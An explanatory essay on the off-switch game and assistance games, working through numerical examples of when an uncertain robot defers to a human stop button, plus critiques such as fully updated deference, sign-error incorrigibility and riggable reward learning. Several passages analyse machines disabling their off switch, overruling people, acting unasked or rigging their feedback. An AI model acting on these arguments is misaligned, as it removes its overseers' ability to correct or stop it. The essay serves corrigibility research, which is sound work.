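Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of its curve at x. Here the formula gives 1 × 0.691 + 2 × 0.352 ≈ 1.40, so Δ is about 0.40. The other formula for Δ gives the same result, 0.31 × 1.28 ≈ 0.40, since crossing is bad with probability 0.31 and the average loss when it is bad is 1.28.

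The table keeps the standard deviation at 2 and varies the mean.

| Mean value of crossing | Best alternative to waiting | Value of that alternative | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Switch off | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | Either | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Act | 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Act | 3 | 3.06 | 0.06 |

The robot's incentive to wait is largest when it has no preference between acting and switching off, and it falls equally as the robot comes to prefer either one. In the first row, the robot expects crossing to do harm and would switch itself off if it couldn't wait for her decision. It waits because she may know better and let it cross, so waiting can also get her coffee that she would have missed.

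Greater confidence about what a person wants weakens a machine's incentive to let her stop it, but does not reverse that incentive. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses Russell's example of an assistant called Rob that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once yields 10 on average and asking first yields 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, and the averages are 40 for booking at once and 40.5 for asking first.

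Uncertainty about the goal helps only if it might change the decision. Suppose the robot knows that the rug is worthless but doesn't know whether the person takes sugar, so bringing the coffee is worth either 8 or 12. The robot is unsure of its reward function, but Δ is 0 because she would let it cross in both cases. The robot has a reason to keep the button only if it thinks its next action might be worse than stopping.

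The proof is short because it assumes that the person always decides correctly and shares the machine's goal, so the machine cannot lose by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a simple model that stands in for many complicated situations. Real people make mistakes, and they often know less than the machine does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational.

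### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the robot's reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem in decision theory, which states that if you can make a free observation before choosing, you should expect to do at least as well as by choosing straight away. The theorem is usually credited to a 1967 note by I. J. Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to Leonard Savage in 1954, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

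The heirloom example shows how the proof works. Each entry in the table is the probability of its column multiplied by the value of the option in that case.

| | Rug is an heirloom | Nobody minds about the rug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −4 | 8 | 4 |
| Stay off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best entry in the column | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that decides now has to choose a whole row, and the best row adds up to 4. A robot that first finds out which column it is in can choose the best entry in that column, and the best entries from all the columns add up to 8. Choosing column by column can never be worse, since the robot could still choose the same row every time. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the two totals are equal only if one option is best whatever the observation, or if the robot already knows what it will observe. In the sugar example, one option is best whatever the robot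 observes.

When the person never makes a mistake, Δ equals the difference between the totals, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information.

Good's theorem assumes that making an observation doesn't change the thing being checked. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker is certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. Neth doubts that advanced machines will meet this condition. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that thinks its updating might go wrong can have good reason to refuse free information. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can also have good reason to refuse it, because the information might mislead it.

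These are fair objections to the claim that a machine will always want to learn, but they do not undermine the theorem about a person who always decides correctly, as long as her decision takes effect automatically. The robot then doesn't have to update its beliefs, because she makes the choice. It also doesn't matter whether the robot is especially cautious, because waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, not just on average. The objections do apply if the robot receives her answer and then makes the final decision itself. Neth also draws this distinction.

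### Presses and lightning

Suppose nobody is watching the robot, but if it waits, there is a 0.2 chance that a thunderstorm will cut its power, whether or not the rug is an heirloom. Waiting yields 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 it would get by crossing at once. The robot would give up as much as 0.8 points for protection from the storm.

Random stops never make waiting strictly better. If the robot gets to cross with a fixed probability q, waiting yields q × E[U] + (1 − q) × 0. Like the averages in the first section, this cannot exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. It can equal the larger value, for example if crossing is worth 0 on average or if the storm never strikes, but then the robot has no reason to prefer waiting.

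The person in the heirloom example also stops the robot 20% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 8 instead of 3.2 because she stops it in exactly the cases where crossing would do harm. A standard identity separates the two effects:

E[q(U) × U] = E[q(U)] × E[U] + Cov(q(U), U)

The first part is what waiting would be worth if the same number of stops came at random, here 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The second part, the covariance, measures how far her decisions follow the value of the action, and here it is 4.8. If lightning caused the stops, the covariance would be zero, because the stops would not depend on the action's value.

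How the robot treats a press of the stop button depends on its model of the person. If a designer represents her as a part of the surroundings that halts the robot with a certain probability, the robot will treat her presses as chance events, like lightning, however carefully she chooses them. The fixed-reward robot in the first section worked this way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same comparison with Soares and colleagues' indifferent machines.

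*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders a machine whatever its goal, but limits the argument to machines that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in intervention. The argument therefore doesn't cover a machine that fits the off-switch game, which is unsure of its goal and sees intervention as a possible correction.

### A robot that is certain

Now suppose that the robot is certain what crossing is worth. U is then a single number, and so is q, the chance that she lets the robot cross. Waiting yields q × U, and the comparison depends on the sign of U:

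- If U is positive, the best alternative is to act, which yields U. So Δ = q × U − U = −(1 − q) × U.
- If U is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which yields 0. So Δ = q × U.

Neither expression can be positive. Each is zero only if the person is sure to allow the good action or sure to stop the bad one. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues printed the two cases the wrong way round. As printed, Δ could never be negative, however badly she chose, which contradicts the result they were proving. Hadfield-Menell gives them correctly in the 2021 thesis.)

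If the robot is certain that crossing is worth 10 and thinks she would stop it one time in twenty, waiting is worth only 9.5, so it crosses without asking. If it is certain that crossing is worth −20 and thinks she would let it cross one time in twenty, waiting is worth −1, so it switches itself off. The first case is the dangerous one because the robot may be wrong, and it would still cross if the rug were an heirloom.

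Certainty has this effect because it makes the covariance zero. If U has only one possible value in the robot's model, her decisions cannot vary with it. A robot that is certain of the reward therefore treats every press as if lightning had caused it, even if it has an accurate record of how often she presses. Suppose it replaces its uncertainty about the rug with the average value of crossing, 4, and remembers that she stops it 20% of the time. It will value waiting at 3.2, the same as in the thunderstorm.

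When the robot is certain and believes that the person never makes a mistake, Δ is 0. Waiting is then only tied for the best option, so the robot has no more reason to protect the button than the indifferent machines in the first section.

### Learning from a press and permitting one

The off-switch game involves both the claim that such a machine learns from a press of its stop button and the claim that it has a reason to permit one. The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

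In the heirloom example, a press raises the probability that the rug is an heirloom from 0.2 to 1. The proof doesn't depend on this update, because the game ends when she presses and the robot has nothing left to decide. Δ would still be 4 if the robot erased its memory after every press. The robot has a reason to leave the button working because it expects, before any press, that she will press in the right cases.

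A machine can also learn from presses and still have a strong reason to prevent them, like the robots in the last section that were penalised for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their result depends on the press being the robot's only source of information about the objective. With another source, even a robot with the right goal might disable the button, learn what it needed and then decide. Suppose the coffee robot could learn about the heirloom without any effort from an old family letter. Reading the letter and then choosing would also be worth 8, so the robot would lose nothing by disabling the button first. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on both how uncertain the machine is and where else it can get information.

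Neth points out that a robot that defers to a person learns whether she objects, but gives up the option of going ahead anyway. If she never makes a mistake, that option is worthless, and deferring is worth as much as learning her answer and then choosing freely. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that keeps the final decision can do better by overruling her, so it may have reason to learn what she thinks but not to let her stop it.

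Learning from the press does matter if the robot can switch itself back on. If it learned nothing, it would still value crossing at 4 and would gain by restarting. Once it has updated its beliefs, it values crossing at −20, so by its own estimate it should stay off.

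## What happens when the person makes mistakes, or the machine becomes sure?

The proof that waiting is never worse than acting assumes that the person always decides correctly. Suppose instead that she decides wrongly at a rate e, whether crossing is good or bad. In the heirloom example, crossing is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. She now lets the robot make a good crossing with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting yields

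0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Acting still yields 4, so waiting is better only if e is below one third. This limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that crossing is good.

| Chance that crossing is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
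| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

With a perfect person, confidence only weakened the robot's reason to keep the button. With a person who makes mistakes, enough confidence reverses it.

The robot has to use its own estimate of e, and overestimating e can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose that crossing is good with probability 0.8 and she errs 5% of the time, but the robot assumes 40%. It crosses without asking and gives up 3.4 points on average. If she errs 40% of the time and the robot assumes 5%, it waits and gives up only 0.8 points. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess low when unsure of β is therefore risky here, because a low β means assuming that she makes more mistakes. That assumption protects a robot that is learning from a press of the stop button, but it also makes the robot more likely to prevent the press.

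The machine may also make mistakes. Neth notes that it might hear "no" when the person said "yes". In the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure of Alice's preference, booking at once yields 40 points and asking first yields 40.5. If Rob mishears a fraction ε of her answers, asking yields 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

### Needless stops and missed ones

People may press too readily or too seldom, and the two faults have different effects. Wängberg and colleagues derive a formula that keeps them apart. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its average value when good, and L the average loss when bad. Let f be the chance that she stops a good action and m the chance that she lets a bad one through. Then

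value of waiting = p × (1 − f) × G − (1 − p) × m × L

and waiting beats acting when

p × f × G < (1 − p) × (1 − m) × L

The left side is the good that her needless stops prevent, and the right side is the harm that her correct stops prevent. (The printed theorem has her chance of being right where m should be, but the proof has the correct version.) In the heirloom example, the condition is 8f < 4(1 − m). If she never stops the robot needlessly, waiting is still better than acting even when she misses nineteen out of twenty bad crossings. If she catches every bad crossing, waiting is still better as long as she stops fewer than half of the good ones.

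Wängberg and colleagues' result is exact only if the person's chance of making a mistake does not depend on how good or bad the action is, though they present it as covering any belief and any pattern of mistakes. A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so the formula understates the value of her decisions.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call another feature of the model counterintuitive. It represents a person who errs as someone who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. They propose instead a person who has trouble telling options apart when their values are close. With only two options, a wrong choice is always the worst choice, so the objection doesn't change the arithmetic. But their model does restore the link between how likely a mistake is and how much is at stake.

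### A bell-curve belief and a toddler

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the case of a noisily rational person and a robot whose belief about U, the value of crossing, is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. She lets the robot cross with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−βU)), where e is now the mathematical constant. With β as a measure of reliability, their result is

Δ = σ² × β × E[q(1 − q)] − |μ| × P(correction)

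A correction is a decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the correction is a press of the stop button, and if μ is negative, it is permission to cross. The first term is the covariance from the last section, written out for a normal distribution. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random.

With μ = 1 and σ = 2, Δ was about 0.40 for a perfect person. At β = 1, the formula gives 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21, whereas Wängberg and colleagues' formula would give only about 0.04. At β = 0.5, the two terms are equal, so Δ is 0. At β = 0, when the person presses at random, Δ is −0.5.

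The break-even point has a simple form. Waiting is the best option exactly when

β > 2|μ| / σ²

To see why, take a positive μ and any stake u. The robot's odds that crossing is worth +u rather than −u are e^(2μu/σ²), and the person's odds of deciding correctly are e^(βu). The robot should wait when she is more likely to be right than its own best guess, which means when β is above 2μ/σ². With μ = 1, she needs a β above 0.5 if σ is 2, above 2 if σ is 1, and above 8 if σ is 0.5. Each time the robot's uncertainty σ halves, the β she needs quadruples.

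Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case where waiting is wrong, in which a self-driving car's only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. σ is small because there is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler's β is close to 0. If the car had a fault, the toddler could hardly tell what it was or what to do about it. They add that the argument depends on the passenger's ability to reason, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

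The argument for disabling the off switch may also apply to a distracted adult. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Hadfield-Menell said that a passenger who has to switch attention back to the road may do worse than the car's best guess. Disabling the switch is reasonable if the car classifies its passengers accurately, but a car that misclassifies a competent adult as a toddler would disable it by the same calculation.

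### When a machine should disobey

So far the robot has inferred what she wants from a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and chooses each time whether to obey. If she has sent the coffee robot around the rug nineteen times and today tells it to go straight across, the new order may be a slip. An obedient robot would cross the rug anyway, but one that infers her preferences from all twenty orders may go around it.

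They prove that the second kind of robot, if its model is correct and it acts on the average of its posterior, does at least as well in every round as one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. The worse her orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it learns more slowly from bad orders. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for her, and any gain over an obedient robot comes from disobeying the rest.

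These guarantees fail if the model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the coffee robot's model considers only distance, and the robot can take the two-metre line over the rug, the three-metre detour or a four-metre loop through the hall. She orders the detour. The straight line is best if she dislikes distance, and the loop is best if she likes it. No weight on distance makes the detour the single best route, so the robot treats her order as a mistake, even the first time. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind carries out an order only if some reward function in its model could make the ordered action best.

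In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually gained the full advantage over an always-obedient robot, because they gradually learned from the orders that those features did not matter. The researchers therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

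They also find that a cruder learner, which ignores the prior and acts on the reward function that makes her orders most probable, is safer in some respects. If any other robot that acts on a single estimate of her reward would follow her first order, this learner follows it too. A wrong β does not change its actions, because β only rescales the rewards it infers. The learner that performs best when the model is correct has neither property.

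A robot can sometimes detect that its model is incomplete. In a test by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it checks whether an estimate of what the person wants, based on that order alone, would have led it to obey. If the model contains the right features, the answer should be yes nearly every time. If it is yes much less often, the robot obeys every later order too. In simulations, this test helped robots whose models lacked features and did not make the others perform worse.

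Hadfield-Menell made a similar point on the AXRP podcast. He said that how far a machine should second-guess people depends on how well its designers have identified what matters to the decision. If the designers are unsure, the machine should defer to people for a long initial period. He also conceded that a machine cannot always tell whether a strange order is a mistake or a sign of something missing from its model, because either could explain the same behaviour.

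### Errors that the machine cannot notice

Ryan Carey shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a faulty robot could pass Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose its software records two different actions as the same one, and the robot performs the worse of the two whenever it chooses that action. The person keeps choosing the better one. Because the robot can't tell the two apart, its predictions of her choices seem perfect to it, so it stops obeying after the trial period and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, it will ignore every later order to shut down.

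Carey's main example is a sign error. Carrying on is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, the programmers get the sign wrong, so the robot believes that carrying on is worth either 2 or 54. It is uncertain about the reward, but carrying on beats the safe alternative either way, as in the sugar example, so it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of all cases the person therefore loses 50 points, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2 points, she loses on average whatever she does.

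A wrong prior has the same effect. If the coffee robot gives an heirloom rug a probability of 0, Bayes' rule keeps it at 0 however many times the person presses the stop button. Every press then looks like a mistake to the robot, which gives it a reason to prevent the next one.

Adam Gleave, discussing Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. (A corrigible machine lets people correct it or shut it down, and CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) That is true, but some methods withstand more errors than others. Carey argues that a stop button is for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on a faultless prior and reward model. This seems right for a failsafe, because people most need to stop a machine when its model is wrong. In the sign-error game, a robot hard-coded to obey the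 shutdown order can earn the person 0.9 points on average, as long as it has no way to avoid receiving the order.

### When the machine has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty would fail as a safeguard even in a machine without a programming error. The machine defers because it may learn something from the person's decision. Once it has gathered all the evidence it can, it has no further reason to defer and acts on the average of the remaining candidates. If that average is badly wrong, people will want to stop it, and it will resist. It can also foresee this point, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, finish learning and act later. This problem is called *fully updated deference*.

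Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is unsure what that colour is, so it has something to learn from people. But it can ask them for the colour, resist shutdown, and make the paperclips anyway.

In the last section's heirloom example, the coffee robot could settle the question by reading an old family letter, and it lost nothing by disabling the button first. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot gains by disabling the button, so learning first can be better than waiting.

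| What the robot does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Waits for her decision | 6.8 |
| Reads the letter and leaves the button working | 7.2 |
| Disables the button, reads the letter, then decides | 8 |

Once the robot has read the letter, it expects her decision only to add mistakes, so it would give up nearly 0.8 points to have the button removed. If the button is removed and the letter turns out to describe a different rug, the robot will be sure of the wrong answer and she will have no way to stop it.

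In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Stuart Russell argues that the machine will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing as long as it might learn more. Yudkowsky replies that the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain.

A machine can remain unsure of a person's goal because of an *inference ceiling*. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an action can leave two goals possible however reliable the person is, because it is best under both. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely. Only this action is best under her real goal, but another action is equally good under the other goal. Seeing her take the first action then raises the probability of her real goal only to two thirds. The machine still has a reason to defer if her pressing the stop button would help tell the two goals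 apart. If nothing would, it has to choose the action that is best on average across the two goals, weighted by their probabilities.

Russell's second answer addresses the plan to resist shutdown and keep observing. Observing is an action that the machine can propose. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem. If it might do harm, for instance by blocking train tracks, the machine should let people decide. This answer works well if a press is still informative and people are reliable. It does not help in the last row of the table, where the robot prefers to observe without the button because it expects some presses to be mistakes.

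His third answer is that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a prior probability of zero. If the prior leaves out the true goal but includes one that is nearly the same, people might still get 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can state a rule for learning human values that comes so close. If someone could, he adds, the machine would not need a stop button, so this would not show that uncertainty makes a machine accept one.

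According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that it could. Even with a broad prior over reward functions, the machine also needs the right account of how people make mistakes, which it cannot learn from their behaviour. Neither side proves how much harm such an error would do, but even a nearly complete model can lead to large losses. For example, the robot that counts only metres measures every route correctly but still stains the rug.

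On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that people's preferences may drift, so a machine that allows for this always has more to learn. It would then stay somewhat uncertain, though perhaps not enough to outweigh people's mistakes. He also said that if the designers set up the inference correctly and the machine really is no longer uncertain, nobody needs the switch. He thinks it is probably a mistake to build machines that end up following a fully rational policy, and he expects managing goals to matter as much as achieving them. He therefore accepts much of Yudkowsky's criticism, and his view is a reason to look for designs that do not rely on uncertainty.

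### Many rounds and the cost of asking

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down gives up only the action it proposed. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds. The robot can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1, but does not know either value. In the first round it proposes a, and the person tells it to shut down. It should obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left in which b might prove worthwhile, it does better to stay on, do nothing that round and propose b in the next.

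They fix this by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. If she can say "wait" and still chooses "shut down", the robot can infer that none of its options is worth having. But if she says "shut down" when she means "wait", or if the robot suspects that she might, it again has a reason to stay on.

Long plans also make mistakes more likely, since a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the robot could ask about small steps, but then it has to ask more often, and each question takes her time and attention. In the heirloom example, asking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4 − 12e points' worth of her time and attention. If she never makes a mistake and each question takes 0.3 points' worth, the robot should stop asking once it is more than 98.5% sure that crossing is good. With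 many similar rugs, it would then occasionally ruin an heirloom without asking.

They do not regard this as a simple failure, because a household robot that asked before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be useless, however safe. A robot that acts without asking when it is fairly sure, but still shuts down when told to, may be what people want. The original game cannot represent such a robot, because "act" covers both crossing without a question and disabling the button. The distinction matters because every question takes her time, whereas a working button takes none until she decides to press it. But she may press it by mistake, so the robot has a reason to leave the button working only while it expects her presses to do more good than harm.

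### Why not make the machine less sure?

If confidence weakens deference, a designer might make the machine less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated version of the game in which the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. Making the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it was strengthened its incentive to wait. But the customer got the most value when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and got less as the uncertainty rose further.

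One reason is that a robot with several options has to choose which one to propose. Suppose exactly one of the drinks it can bring is worth 10 to the person and the others are worth −5. Given the evidence, there is a 90% chance that she wants coffee. She never makes a mistake, but she can only accept or reject a single proposal.

| Robot's belief | Its incentive to wait (Δ) | Actual value to her |
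|---|---|---|
| Matches the evidence | 0.5 | 9 |
| Two drinks equally likely | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ten drinks equally likely | 1 | 1 |

A robot that ignores the evidence proposes drinks at random, and she rejects most of them. This is safe because she never gets a drink she dislikes, but the robot seldom brings the one she wants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, too, the same incentive to wait led to a greater loss of value when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that giving machines a reason to accept oversight will probably get harder as their decisions become more complex.

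A robot that is too uncertain also defers to people who make mistakes. Suppose crossing the rug is good with probability 0.99 and the person errs 10% of the time, so that acting is worth 9.7 points and waiting 8.9. If the designer sets the robot's probability to 0.5, it will wait, and the person will lose about 0.8 points on average. A designer might accept that loss if the 0.99 came from a model that could be wrong, because waiting protects the person if it is. Whether the protection justifies the loss depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, which the designer cannot learn from the model itself.

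## What if the machine knows things the person does not, or can influence the press?

In the last section, the person decided wrongly because she slipped or could not judge. A careful person can also decide wrongly because the machine has information she lacks. The coffee robot's gripper may detect that the cup is cracked, while the person in the armchair sees only her coffee arriving.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* extends the off-switch game to such cases. The person and the machine each see part of a randomly chosen state of the world. The machine then acts, switches itself off or waits for her decision, as before. The other assumptions favour waiting as much as possible: both players have the same payoff, she is perfectly rational, and asking her takes no time.

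### Deleting files

A person asks an assistant program to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

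| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete anything.

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the code is worth 3 or −5 to her with equal probability, an average of −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she lets it run. The table compares this assistant with one that runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern.

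| System and code | Always wait | Run legacy code unasked, wait with modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | 0 (she stops it) | 3 (it runs) |
| 1.0, modern | 0 (she stops it) | 0 (she stops it) |
| 2.0, legacy | −1 (she lets it run) | −1 (it runs) |
| 2.0, modern | 5 (she lets it run) | 5 (she lets it run) |
| Average | 1 | 7/4 |

The combination of policies in the last column does better than any other. So even an assistant with the right goal and a perfectly rational partner does best by bypassing her half the time.

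The earlier proof that waiting is never worse than acting assumed that she allows an action exactly when it is good. With legacy code, she instead stops the action on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. The covariance between her decisions and the value of the action is −1 with legacy code, compared with zero in the lightning example. With modern code it is 2.5, so the assistant has a strong reason to ask.

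### Who should decide

If the person knows everything the machine knows, the two can do as well as possible with the machine always waiting. They can also do as well as possible with it never waiting if the machine knows everything she knows. In both cases, neither has to know the whole truth. Waiting always worked in the original game because the person knew everything the machine knew, as well as her own preferences.

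Free communication has the same effect as shared knowledge. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run only the code that matched her system, and the average would rise to 2. The average would also rise to 2 if she told the assistant her version and the assistant then decided by itself. Both arrangements give the same shared payoff, so if asking her to decide reduced it even slightly, the arrangement without a button would have the higher payoff.

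### More information, less waiting

A machine can wait less often as the person learns more. This happens in a variant of the file game with three versions of the system and two types of code, where all six combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of her version number. If the digit is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she stops it. If the digit is 2, she lets the code run. The assistant then does best by always waiting.

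If she can see the full version number, she still stops the code on version 1.0, but she lets it run on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. Both decisions are right for code B but wrong for code A, because stopping A on version 1.0 gives up 1 point and running it on version 1.1 loses 2. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B.

| What she sees and what the assistant does | Total with code A | Total with code B | Average over all six cases |
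|---|---|---|---|
| First digit, always waits | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Whole number, always waits | 1 | 6 | 7/6 |
| Whole number, runs code A unasked | 2 | 6 | 4/3 |

The extra digit makes her better off but also halves the number of cases in which the assistant leaves the decision to her. Giving the machine less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, an assistant that fixes bugs asks for permission when it sees few or some bugs, but not when it sees many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

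Limited communication can have the same effect. One construction gives the assistant three possible observations. If it cannot send messages, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to distinguish two of the observations, waits for her decision after those, and acts alone after the third. With three messages it can tell her everything, so it can always wait again. The observations after which it still waits in the two-message case can be as rare as one likes. (With the payoffs as printed, always waiting does equally well in that case, but raising one payoff by half breaks the tie.)

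These examples are constructed, and the researchers leave open how often similar cases occur in practice, but they show that a designer cannot count on information alone to make a machine defer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks waiting above the task, so the machine waits regardless of what each side knows. In the first file game, this would lower the average from 7/4 to 1.

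### A question that nobody takes as a warning

A machine that knows of a danger may also fail to ask because asking would not change anything. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab is worth −840 on average to an operator who cares about safety. With a sound bracket it would be worth 430. She can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects

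0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Since asking takes 100 points' worth of effort and would not stop the grab, the robot doesn't ask.

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has seen a hazard. The operator then stops it whenever it asks, and they lose 100 points instead of 840. The robot may not know whether she cares about the hazard, but even if the chance that she does is only one half, the rule gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points per grab. A robot that asked before every grab would lose this benefit, because she could no longer tell from the question that it had seen a hazard. Without such a rule, she would eventually learn from experience, since nine in ten hazardous grabs end in a visible spill, but only after the damage. Unlike the coffee robot, the robot in this model also cannot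 call off the action itself.

### Choosing what to learn

So far the machine could choose only whether to ask. If it learns its goal from presses, it may also gain by affecting when they happen. The lander avoided stops by never landing, because each stop lost it points. Even a machine that loses nothing by being stopped can prefer one answer to another if one of the goals it might learn is easier to achieve.

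*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that learn a reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. A child who aims to be a banker will score 10, while one who aims to be a doctor will score 1 because becoming a doctor is harder. How the child can influence the answer depends on what the parents would say.

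| What the parents would say | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, on either career with equal probability | Banker half the time | Banker half the time |
| Each picks a career at random | Banker half the time | Banker half the time |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | Banker | Doctor |

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's choices can change the average of the reward functions it may end up with. When the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, the child can pick its goal by picking a parent, so it asks the mother, whose goal is easier to score well on. It would do so even if asking her took 1 point off its score under either goal, because it would still score 9, compared with 1 if it asked the father.

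When each parent picks at random, the child cannot shift the odds, so the process is not riggable. But it can still be *influenced*, because whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the outcome. This influence can be harmful. Suppose a coin decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but its goal is now for its opponent to win, which is much easier to arrange. Similarly, if a press and silence were equally likely, a robot could rewire its button so that a press counted as approval and silence as an objection, which would reverse every answer without changing the odds.

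The condition that rules out influence is

P(r | h) = Σ P(r | w) × P(w | h)

Here r is a reward function, h is everything the machine has done and seen, and the sum runs over all possible worlds w. The world, including the person, determines which reward function is right. The machine's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in. A process that meets this condition cannot be rigged either. The child's question meets the condition if the parents always agree, since asking either one then reveals an answer that was already settled.

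An assistance game meets the condition in theory, because the person's goal is drawn at random before the robot acts and the robot then updates by Bayes' rule. The robot should learn nothing about the goal from a press it caused, or from the absence of a press it prevented. The condition can fail if the robot predicts presses with one model and interprets them with another.

In the earlier example, crossing the rug is worth 2 if the rug does not matter and −3 if it does, and the probability that it matters is 0.2. With β at 1, a press raised that probability to 0.67 and silence lowered it to 0.01. Suppose a designer makes these two updates a fixed rule, and the robot later finds out that the person never presses while she is asleep. It can make a test crossing while she watches or while she sleeps. On the next trip, it will cross only if it then expects crossing to be worth more than standing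 still, which is worth 0.

| Test crossing | Probability that the rug matters, afterwards | Expected score on the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| While she watches | 0.67 or 0.01, averaging 0.2 | 1.38 |
| While she sleeps, using the fixed rule | 0.01 for certain | 1.93 |
| While she sleeps, treating silence as no evidence | 0.2 | 1.00 |

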